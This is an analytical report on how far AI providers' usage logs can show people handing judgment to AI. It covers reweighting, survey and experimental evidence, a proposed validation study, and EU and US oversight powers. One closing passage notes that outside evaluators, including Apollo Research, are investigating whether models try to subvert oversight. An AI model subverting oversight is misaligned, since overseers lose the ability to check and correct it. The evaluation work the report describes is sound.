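Reweighting to match the workforce shrinks the composite's estimate by 93 percent, leaving it indistinguishable from zero, and shrinks Copilot's by 42 percent. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller drop for Copilot because its mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's.

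They also report that consumer and business data from Anthropic give estimates with opposite signs, but this is weak evidence that the effects are opposite. All ten estimates in the table are negative. The opposite signs appear only in a separate comparison, where they rebuilt the composite from consumer data alone and from business data alone. The consumer versions give estimates from −0.076 to −0.098, and the business versions from +0.015 to +0.055, but none of the positive estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern also doesn't hold without 2020 and 2021. The consumer estimates are then the positive ones in August and November 2025, and both are positive in February 2026.

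The most striking result also depends on the pandemic years. Without them, the composite's estimate is close to zero even before reweighting, leaving little for a correction to remove. Yin and Ogut's text and tables also disagree on an important check, whether employment in more and less exposed occupations was moving in parallel before 2023. They write in one passage that none of seven measures fails this test, but their supplementary tables show six failing. If exposed occupations were already on a different path, none of these estimates is good evidence of what AI did to employment.

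The regressions are more convincing as a test of the exposure measures, which is mainly how Yin and Ogut present them. An exposure score ought to describe an occupation, so it shouldn't matter much which company's users supplied the data. But even within Claude.ai, about 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between December 2024 and February 2026.

The results for forecasts of job growth differ even more. With the published composite, forecast growth over the decade is 0.70 percentage points lower for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. With Copilot's data, it is 1.50 points lower. With ChatGPT's data, which cover only broad groups of occupations, it is 1.74 points higher, and with a survey of AI use at work it is 1.67 points higher. Someone with only one of these sources could conclude with some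 confidence that AI use is associated with slower or faster forecast job growth, depending on the source.

### Errors in the weights

Reweighting assumes the analyst knows which occupation each conversation belongs to. Yin and Ogut take the occupations from Anthropic's data, where a classifier inferred them from the text. The matching errors that Bick and colleagues describe therefore also affect the weights.

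If the clinic manager asks Claude to improve a rejection letter and the classifier treats this as a writer's task, the conversation falls under arts, design and media and gets a weight of 0.13. Under management, it would get 1.65, about 12 times as much. In the raw data, this error only puts the conversation in the wrong row, but after reweighting it also changes how much the conversation counts towards the overall delegation share.

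The errors are probably worst where the weights are largest. Personal use made up 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, and many of the conversations matched to food preparation may well have come from people cooking at home. Reweighting would count each of these more than twelve times, as if professional cooks had written them. Much of education's 13.5 percent may also come from students, whose coursework made up 12 percent of all conversations. An analyst should remove personal use and coursework before calculating weights.

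Dividing by the representation ratio also suits some measures better than others. If a measure is an occupation's share of conversations, dividing it by the ratio returns the occupation's share of employment, as Yin and Ogut point out, and the result contains no information about AI. Their hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund has this problem. Allocating the money by Claude.ai conversations sends about $3.9 billion to well-paid occupations in which most workers have degrees. Their "workforce-weighted" alternative allocates it by employment alone. Comparing the two allocations shows that conversation shares favour well-paid workers, but it doesn't show which workers AI puts at risk.

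Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure counts a task as covered once its use passes a threshold. After a programming task reaches that threshold, a hundred times as many conversations would not raise its coverage. Yin and Ogut, however, describe the measure as weighting tasks by their share of conversations, and their correction assumes that the score rises in proportion to an occupation's presence on the platform. Dividing the programmers' 75 percent by computing's ratio of 9.5 gives about 8 percent, which is no longer a measure of how much of their work Claude covers. The 93 percent reduction therefore probably overstates how much of the original estimate came from Claude's unusual users.

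The threshold causes bias among occupations with few Claude users, and the correction can't remove it because a score of zero divided by any number is still zero. Lowering the threshold for underrepresented occupations would address the problem more directly.

### Differences within a channel and within an occupation

The consumer and business channels differ in the kind of use as well as in who uses them, although Yin and Ogut argue that only the users differ, since the model, the classifier and the calculation are the same. Automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. A program that checks sales leads all night could add thousands of records to sales occupations without a salesperson typing anything. No workforce share is the right weight for such records, because their number depends on how someone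 wrote the software.

Selection also occurs within occupations. Suppose half of nurses' AI-assisted work is paperwork, which they delegate 60 percent of the time, and half is clinical questions, which they delegate 20 percent of the time. Their true delegation share is 40 percent. If their hospitals provide a separate tool for clinical questions, 90 percent of their Claude conversations may concern paperwork, and their delegation share in the log will be 56 percent. If nurses are also underrepresented in the log, weighting them by their share of the workforce will increase the effect of this error on the total.

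Yin and Ogut can't correct for this because no survey measures workers' time on tasks in the same categories as the logs. They treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. For employment, the composite gives a decline of 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points. The true effect lies in that range only if selection within occupations distorts the estimate in the same direction as selection between them, and doesn't reverse the order of the two estimates. Yin and Ogut find this assumption plausible because early adopters may both work in the most suitable occupations and choose the most rewarding tasks, but they acknowledge that current data can't test it. The assumption could fail in the nurses' case, because the hospital's choice of software determines which of their tasks reach the log.

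### People whom no weight can restore

Reweighting can make the observed cooks count for more, but it adds no information about cooks who never use AI. In the three-occupation example, only 27 percent of workers use AI. If the others delegate nothing, the average delegation rate across all workers is 11 percent, not 39. Even the 11 percent could be wrong as a measure of displaced judgment, since a cook who has never used a chatbot may work shifts that an AI scheduled.

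Omitting people whose work has already gone is a more serious problem, because the delegation share can then fall as displacement rises. Suppose 100 appointment clerks have ten conversations a week each. Sixty of them delegate in 80 percent of their conversations and 40 in 20 percent, so the delegation share is 56 percent. Their employer then replaces the 60 with a booking system from another supplier. The next release shows a delegation share of 20 percent for appointment clerks, even though software has taken over most of the work.

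Reweighting can't correct this, because the 40 remaining clerks differ from the 60 who left. Weighting to current employment would hide the loss further, since the occupation has shrunk. If the booking system ran on Claude, its requests would appear in the business data, but nothing would link them to the clerks who left. An analyst who suspects such a change should use the occupation's earlier employment as the base and find out separately what happened to the people who left.

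### What to publish

Publishers should report consumer and business traffic separately and state which accounts and dates each figure covers. They should give a reweighted figure beside each unweighted one and state which population it represents. For a claim about people who use AI at work, the weights should come from a survey of AI users, not from total employment. Where users have stated their occupations, publishers can calculate the weights once from the stated occupations and once from the inferred ones, and show how much the result changes. Researchers who use exposure scores should also follow Yin and Ogut's advice to rerun their analysis with data from another platform.

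Publishers should also put user-weighted figures beside conversation-weighted ones. They would calculate the delegation share for each account and publish the average. This is straightforward for consumer products, although some people share an account and others have several. It works less well for the API, where one account may serve a whole company. For API traffic, the publisher could weight by customer and say so. Reporting how much of the traffic comes from the most active 1 percent of accounts would show readers why the two figures differ.

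If the weighted and unweighted figures are close, the choice of population matters little, at least among the people observed. If they differ as much as 53.5, 39 and 31 percent, a public body should quote the figure that matches its claim and report the others alongside it.

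## Checking log results against evidence from outside the logs

Weighting can correct for who appears in the logs, but it can't show whether the AI made the decision in a conversation labelled as delegation. Checking that takes evidence from outside the chats, such as surveys, data on working time, employment records and experiments. Most of this evidence is about who does the work; much less is about who decides, and the best of that comes from experiments.

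### What Claude users say about their own work

Anthropic's linked survey compares respondents' answers with their use of Claude. For each of about 9,700 respondents, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June 2026 and calculated the share that counted as automation. It left out people with fewer than five sessions.

Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today. Their estimates were systematically higher than observed exposure, the score based partly on what people already do with Claude, though the two rose together across occupations. Anthropic suggests that the gap arises because not everybody does every task in their occupation, and because the survey mostly reached frequent users. The estimates also include tasks that AI could do but people don't yet use it for, so they should be higher even if both measures are accurate.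 Neither measure shows who makes the decisions. The clinic manager, for example, might say that AI could write all her letters because she has already decided what they will say.

The survey also offers some evidence on whether people's ability to judge is weakening. Respondents who automated more were more optimistic about their pay, job security and autonomy, and more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable. 68 percent of respondents said they learn more with AI, and this share hardly varied with how much they automated. This result doesn't rule out skill erosion. Heavy delegators might be expected to report learning less if delegation weakened their skills, but Anthropic notes that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

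Sampling noise could explain part of the flat result. If half of someone's sessions are automated, the share in a random sample of 20 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points. Anthropic's figures imply that the shares vary between respondents with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so roughly a quarter of the variance could come from sampling so few sessions. Sampling error of that size would flatten a slope by about a quarter, and by more for people with only five sessions, but it would not hide a steep decline in learning. The bigger weakness is that people rate their own learning, and someone who has gradually stopped weighing applicants for herself may not notice.

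The respondents were also a narrow group. Only 12 percent were women, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. If half the respondents had been women and the gap had stayed the same, the average automation share would have been nearly three points lower. That difference is not much smaller than the four-point changes between some of Anthropic's releases.

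### What other workers say they hand over

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey that doesn't depend on any AI provider's users. In July 2026, the research organisation and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. The respondents belonged to a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses, which reduces the bias that arises when people volunteer.

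According to Epoch AI, the survey asked whether AI now handles "mostly all, or all, of any task" that respondents or their teams had previously delegated to a contractor or coworker. One in five said yes for at least one of the ten tasks, with a margin of error of about two percentage points at 90 percent confidence. The figures for single tasks were much lower. Analysing data was the most common, at 7.1 percent of respondents, compared with 5.7 percent for reading work documents and 5.3 percent for maintaining records.

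The survey's wording determines which kind of displacement it can detect. If the clinic manager used to ask the senior nurse to compare applicants and now asks an assistant, she should answer yes. If she always ranked applicants herself and now copies the assistant's ranking without reading it, she should answer no, because she never delegated the task to a person, even though she has handed over her own judgment. The 20 percent is therefore not an estimate of displaced judgment. It isn't a lower bound either, since many of the tasks may have involved few decisions.

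The question supplies the comparison with earlier work that logs lack, but some AI-assisted work has no earlier version. In a 2025 survey of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done.

Epoch AI also found that workers kept 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, including 6 percent that they didn't change at all. They heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. These figures are better evidence of who does the writing than of who decides. The manager can overrule the AI with a minor edit, such as swapping the first two names on a shortlist. She can also make a major edit by rewriting every sentence of its reasoning, yet still accept its decision by keeping the order.

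The survey also helps interpret the automation share. Of workers who design computer systems or software, 57 percent use AI for that task, but only 10 percent say AI does all or nearly all of it. For the other nine tasks, that share is below 7 percent. Anthropic classed 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations as automation in November 2025. Both findings can be accurate, because a user can delegate an entire request to the AI even if that request is only a small part of the job.

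### Time spent and checks that logs miss

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) compares the mix of Claude sessions with estimates of how scientists spend their time. It covers 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans from August and September 2026. The percentages in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Research activity | Claude chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions | Estimated working time |
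|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7 | 48.1 | 27.6 |
| Data gathering | 11.5 | 11.9 | 28.6 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2 | 2.1 | 7.1 |

In an accompanying survey, 528 scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results. Scientists may be keeping the important judgments and handing over the analysis, and Anthropic suggests that some do prefer to develop ideas themselves. But it also suggests that ideas may come up in sessions labelled as something else. For example, a scientist who asks Claude to look for patterns in a dataset may come away with a hypothesis, and the session will still count as data analysis.

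Who proposes an idea is more informative than how often ideas come up. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. A small category of messages can therefore include some in which people hand consequential judgments to the AI.

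Neither the session shares nor the time estimates measure how carefully scientists check the results. If a scientist spends an afternoon redoing Claude's analysis by hand, that is working time spent on data analysis, but the log doesn't record it. Liao and colleagues measured the part of checking that does appear in chats. On average, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request required more expertise. That pattern is consistent with careful review, but a scientist who reads an answer closely and finds nothing wrong sends no follow-up, so the logs can't distinguish that scientist from one who never reads the answer.

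Agents can produce more output than people have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the calculation, which assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research.

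An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9 percent of that output, which would take 424 hours to read in full. People must therefore read selectively or rely on tests and summaries. They may still make the decisions themselves, since a programmer can check a script by running it and can settle the important choices in advance. But a log of all the text doesn't show which 10 or 20 hours' worth somebody read.

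Time stamps record how long an agent waited for human input, which can be much longer than the time a person spent reviewing its work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. If an employee runs ten agents for an hour and each waits for 48 minutes, the logs contain 480 minutes of waiting. The employee has at most 60 minutes to review the agents' work, and may spend some of that time in a meeting.

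The share of staff sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes the same figure as 22 percent of employees' time. A share of sessions, unlike a share of time, reveals little about how people divide their attention. Hochstein notes that some of this management is setting one agent to review another's output. A log of such a session contains a review, but a person may have made none of the judgments in it. Such a case is closer to an organisation removing a human role than to an individual handing over a task.

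Tracking what later happens to the work is a better check. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the staff study, people deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as human-written code. This is reassuring about obvious faults but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and reviewers short of time may notice fewer. Anthropic is also an extreme case. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, with a stock market listing expected soon.

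### Jobs and hiring

Employment records are more reliable than self-reports, but what they measure is less closely related to judgment. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to government records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including teaching, accounting and software development. The paper compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who didn't. By December 2024, the estimated effects were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent.

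Employment of early-career workers declined in occupations exposed to AI. But the trend was similar in workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't, so Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adopting firms were not driving the decline. A difference in employment between occupations with high and low exposure scores may therefore not be due to AI.

The Danish results neither confirm nor refute a change in judgment, because a manager who copies the assistant's rankings may work the same hours for the same pay as one who overrules them. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. Some also had new tasks created by the chatbots, such as checking AI output for quality and compliance. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users reported new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. A worker who oversees AI output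 may be making the final decision or merely approving the AI's, and payroll records look the same in both cases. The data also end before coding agents came into wide use.

Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that are Anthropic customers for a more recent study that shares the title of Microsoft's, *Working with AI*. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for their variety, not to represent the economy. The pattern fits national figures, however. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far,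 Fortune (2026) reported.

A company can hire fewer people without handing any decisions to AI, for instance because its staff write letters faster, and it can hand over decisions without changing its hiring. Individual cases from the interviews are therefore more useful here than the counts. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after it introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules. If the rules settle every case, the agent only applies decisions that people made earlier. But if a rule requires "adequate" evidence, the agent has to decide what is adequate, as the reviewers would have done. A researcher would need the rules and a sample of borderline documents to find out which happened.

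Another company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. The executives and the AI now each do part of the evaluation that the analysts used to do. Neely adds that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. If so, hiring fewer juniors could weaken judgment across a profession ten years from now, even if nobody currently employed loses any skill.

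Anthropic itself has seen a similar change. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of its technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The number of juniors may still have risen, because the company is growing fast. If technical staff doubled from 100 to 200, for example, the number of juniors would rise from 21 to 28. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, which suggests they think people must still supply judgment.

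Some employers are trying to preserve that learning. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that law firms have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors develop judgment. Testing whether this works would mean giving the juniors flawed drafts to review on their own. Asking their managers may not be enough, because staff may hide how AI affects their work. At one company, Huxiu reports, an executive discovered that staff were concealing that AI saved them ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

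### Experiments on judgment

In *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI’s Impact on Cognition*, Zhi and Lee recommend measuring judgment with a structured task that has an established scoring method, while software records what people do during it. They illustrate this with their own experiment, in which 393 people read a set of documents, made a decision and defended it in an essay. Some participants could use a chatbot throughout, others only at the beginning, only near the end, or not at all. Some had enough time and others too little.

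Access to the chatbot from the start improved participants' essays when they had too little time, but made them worse when they had enough. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, even though their scores did. This mismatch is a good reason not to conclude much from the flat learning result in Anthropic's linked survey.

The logs from the experiment would have been misleading without the scores. Participants rarely copied the chatbot's text, so a measure based on copying would suggest that they did their own thinking. Zhi and Lee compared the arguments in each essay with those in the chatbot's replies. With more time, participants who had the chatbot from the start added few arguments that it hadn't already given them. The chatbot may have narrowed what they considered, even though they wrote the essays themselves. A label such as "collaboration"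 wouldn't capture this possible effect on decisions within a task.

Weakened ability has to be tested differently, by having people perform without the AI. Zhi and Lee describe an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues on students' reading. Students who used only a chatbot did worse on tests of comprehension and retention than students who took notes, whether or not the note-takers also had the chatbot. Students with both tools sent the chatbot fewer prompts, apparently because they were busy with their notes, so they might have looked less engaged in a chat log. However, the experiment tested comprehension and memory rather than judgment, and a single reading task can't show the effect of relying on AI for a year.

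Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment and Anthropic's test with a dangerous command are direct evidence that people defer to an AI even when they make the final choice. But the hiring experiment used simulated recommendations instead of conversations, and the command test examined approvals, so neither shows whether a classifier can tell from transcripts who is deferring.

Researchers can also assign AI at random outside the laboratory. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the baseline for a larger study. That study includes a randomised experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code. It is about productivity, but it could also measure judgment if both groups reviewed a few analyses with planted errors.

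### A study that could validate the labels

To validate a label such as "delegation", researchers need the transcript, the person's final decision and control over the AI's advice, all for the same case. Suppose they recruit clinic managers and give each one four shortlists of invented applicants. Each shortlist has two applicants who are about equally good and better than the rest. The managers can question an assistant as much as they like, and it recommends one of those two at random. The managers then record their choice outside the chat.

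Two people label every transcript without knowing the recommendation's random assignment or the final choice, and the company runs its own classifier on the same transcripts. For each label, the researchers calculate

influence = P(chooses A when the AI recommends A) − P(chooses A when the AI recommends B)

If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the assistant recommends, this is the share of decisions that count as the AI's, because the manager would have followed either recommendation. The results might look like this:

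| Label | Chooses A when AI recommends A | Chooses A when AI recommends B | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
| Collaboration | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

In this example, the label would be informative, although the AI would still have decided a fifth of the cases labelled as collaboration. If both rows showed 40 points, the label would not help to identify who decides, no matter how often coders agreed on it.

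The number of managers depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference in influence at the usual 5 percent significance level. With four groups of equal size and the most cautious assumption about variance, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.2² = 196 conversations

or 784 in total. If only a quarter of the conversations count as delegation, the total rises to about 1,050. One manager's four decisions will also resemble each other. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between them, the researchers should multiply the total by 1 + 3 × 0.2, which gives about 1,670 conversations from 420 managers. That is slightly more people than took part in Zhi and Lee's experiment.

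A classifier's errors would further raise the number of managers needed. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, a true difference of 20 points would appear as only 13, and detecting it would take 2.3 times as many managers. These errors are one reason to have people label the transcripts too. If the human labels predict influence and the classifier's don't, the company should fix the classifier, but if neither set does, it needs a different definition of what is being labeled.

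The recommendation could also affect the label. A manager who dislikes the assistant's choice may argue with it, so the conversation is labeled as collaboration, while one who agrees may stop there. The researchers would then be comparing different kinds of managers under each label. They can check whether the labels are equally common when the assistant recommends A and when it recommends B. They should also label the messages sent before the recommendation separately, since those can't depend on it.

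Following advice about two equally good applicants does little harm, so the study should include a fifth shortlist with a planted error, such as a recommendation to hire the applicant with the lapsed licence. With 420 managers, the study could estimate the share who miss the error to within about five percentage points. Testing whether the assistant weakens managers' own judgment would take a longer study, in which a random half of them get the assistant for several months and then everyone ranks applicants without it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores would take about 390 managers in each group.

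An arrangement like Anthropic's pilot with outside institutions could give researchers access to the classifier. Because the applicants are invented and the managers would consent, outsiders could read every transcript. But the managers would know they were taking part in a study, and might check the assistant's work more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

The results would also apply only to similar decisions. If 45 percent of real shortlisting conversations counted as delegation, the influence figures in the table would imply that the AI in effect decided 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 20, or 38 percent, of them. Applying the same figures to software or medical conversations would require another study, because programmers and nurses who delegate may check the AI's answers very differently.

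## What oversight bodies can conclude from the logs and what else they need

A regulator, statistics office or legislature will rarely have an experiment of that kind. More often it will have a company's usage report, which is good evidence about traffic on the product but much weaker evidence about who made a decision.

### Claims a usage report can support

The verdicts in this table apply to a careful report that names its unit, its classifier and the accounts it covers, with all three unchanged since the previous release. "Supported" means that such a report is enough by itself to draw the conclusion.

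| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Use for legal drafting rose on this product" | Supported | The claim covers one product and one kind of task. The classifier will file some drafts under editing, but it does so in both periods. |
| "Some people let the AI make personal decisions" | Supported | A few clear transcripts, read by a person, prove that something happens, though not how often. |
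| "Users delegate more than last year" | Supported with conditions | The publisher must show that the rise remains within each channel and among both new and long-standing users. |
| "Lawyers delegate more than accountants" | Supported with conditions | Users must have stated their occupations, and the classifier must be equally accurate on legal and financial conversations. |
| "Ranking requests without criteria have tripled, so inspectors should look at hiring" | Supported with conditions | Someone must first rule out a new feature or a new group of customers as the cause. |
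| "AI now makes 45 percent of decisions" | Unsupported | The automation share counts conversations in which users hand over work, which may involve few decisions. |
| "Judgment in hiring is passing to AI" | Unsupported | Logs lack the final choice, the choice people would have made without AI, and any screening inside other software. |
| "Firms hire fewer juniors because of AI" | Unsupported | This takes employers' records and a comparison with similar firms that did not adopt AI. |
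| "No displacement is occurring" | Unsupported | AI may be making decisions that never reach this company's logs. |

The claim that delegation is rising, which legislators are especially likely to quote, can be misleading even if every conversation is labeled correctly. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* (Urwin, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's fifth Economic Index report: newer users handed over the whole task in 38.1 percent of conversations, compared with 29.4 percent for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. If newer users' share of conversations grew from 30 to 60 percent, the overall share of conversations in which users handed over the whole task would rise from 32.0 to 34.6 percent, even if nobody changed their habits.

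Comparisons between professions can be wrong if the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose lawyers and accountants both delegate in 40 percent of conversations, and the classifier catches 80 percent of those cases in each group. If it mislabels 5 percent of the lawyers' other conversations as delegation and 15 percent of the accountants', the report will show delegation rates of 35 percent for lawyers and 41 percent for accountants.

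A little arithmetic shows why a log can't rule displacement out. Let c be the fraction of the relevant decisions that the log covers, and s the share of those that the AI in effect makes. The AI's share of all the decisions then lies between

c × s and c × s + (1 − c)

If the log covers 20 percent of hiring decisions and the AI makes 5 percent of those, the AI's share of all hiring decisions could be anything from 1 to 81 percent. Even a perfectly labelled log would have to cover 90 percent of decisions to narrow that range to 10 percentage points. Outside evidence can narrow it more easily. If a survey showed that employers make half of the unlogged decisions without any software, the upper limit would fall to 41 percent.

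### Dependence on the providers

A company can influence how people read its data by choosing which figure to put first. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), Google's announcement of ATLAS, describes task automation at work as "uncommon" so far. It supports this with the share for non-routine cognitive work, which is under 10 percent, and doesn't mention the much higher share for routine work. "Uncommon" is a fair description of work as a whole, but a labour ministry worried about clerical jobs would need the figure for routine work.

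An AI company's commercial interests can conflict. When selling to employers, it benefits if its AI seems to finish whole tasks, but it may also face public anger about jobs, in which case it benefits if its AI seems only to help. A reader therefore can't correct for those interests by simply adjusting the company's figures up or down.

AI companies also decide when to publish, which weeks to sample and whether to continue a series. Statistics offices usually announce their release dates in advance, partly so that nobody can hold back an awkward figure.

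Each company sees only conversations with its own product, and it may soon see fewer of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that detects misuse while keeping business customers' data in cloud storage that the customers control. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in industries including health care, finance, law and the public sector. If these customers' conversations never enter Anthropic's records, its statistics could miss many workplaces where decisions have serious consequences.

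Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave no central log when people run them on their own machines. If a company that sells recruitment software replaced Claude with such a model, Anthropic's data would contain fewer automated hiring requests, even if the software kept rejecting the same applicants.

The companies can fairly reply that they publish these statistics voluntarily. Outsiders can reanalyse Anthropic's public datasets, as Yin and Ogut did when they criticised its exposure scores. Google had two outside economists, Diane Coyle and David Autor, contribute to ATLAS. Iscenko and Strand also list products that ATLAS omits, including Google Translate, the AI Overviews in Google Search, enterprise platforms and coding agents.

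Privacy is also a constraint. Google removes all links between the ATLAS data and the underlying user logs, which protects users but prevents anyone from tracing a doubtful label back to its conversation. Data protection law and contracts with business customers limit what else a company can share.

A company that publishes an unflattering figure also risks bad press that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. Public bodies should therefore ask every large provider for the same figures. If they make demands only of the companies that already publish figures, those companies may well stop publishing them.

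### Legal powers in the European Union

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. This made it the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The duties that come with the designation were not yet in force in early December. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, while Pinsent Masons puts it in January 2027.

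Article 40 of the DSA lets the Commission and the national regulator demand the data they need to check compliance. Researchers the regulator has vetted can also request data to study systemic risks in the EU. The law's list of these risks includes harm to fundamental rights, public health and people's well-being, but not effects on employment or on who makes decisions at work. A study of whether people follow ChatGPT's medical advice would probably qualify, but a study of hiring would probably have to focus on discrimination. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

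It is also unclear to what extent the designation covers ChatGPT's business accounts. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions raised by the designation to remain open until the Commission's supervision progresses.

The EU AI Act will give authorities better evidence about individual decisions. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically and allow human oversight, and their providers must monitor how they perform in use. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A labour inspector could compare these logs with the employer's hiring records to see how often the final choice followed the AI's ranking.

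Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Even once the duties apply, an event log needn't contain a full conversation. The duties also may not cover a clinic manager who pastes job applications into a general chatbot that its provider never intended for hiring. And the Act doesn't require AI companies to publish how much their users delegate.

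### American proposals and official surveys

In the United States, a bill called the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large companies and federal agencies report how AI affects their workforce. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) lists what they would have to count each quarter: people laid off because of AI, people hired because of it, previously occupied jobs left unfilled, and people in retraining. Each figure would carry an industry code, and the list includes no conversation data.

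Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee. Three House members introduced their version in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Both versions will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

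Such reports would fill a gap, because people who lose their jobs disappear from the logs. But they would count jobs instead of decisions, so they would miss a manager who copies an AI's rankings and keeps her job. They could also miss cuts in planned hiring, because an unfilled job counts only if someone held it before. The company that cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 percent might therefore have little to report. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* also cites experts who warn that unclear definitions could make the law hard to enforce.

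Official surveys already cover AI, but mostly whether firms use it. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers businesses' current and expected use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also asks firms what they use AI for, but neither survey measures who makes the decisions.

A statistics office could ask workers whether they had formed their own view the last time they used AI to choose between people or options. It would be better to sample managers and recruiters directly, because a general survey would reach too few people who use AI for such choices. If 3 percent of 5,000 respondents had used AI to choose between job applicants, only 150 could answer about hiring, and the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. It would also be better to give some of the managers and recruiters a test with planted errors, since people are poor judges of how much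 they defer to AI.

### What auditors inside the companies can see

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access is similar to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to assess the company's models and safety practices.

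Usage statistics are not part of that stated purpose, and the team could not recheck them from customers' conversations. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic withholds information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and makes the final decision on what falls within them.

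OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI describes their initial focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research has six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert oversight. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the four has a published scope that covers usage statistics.

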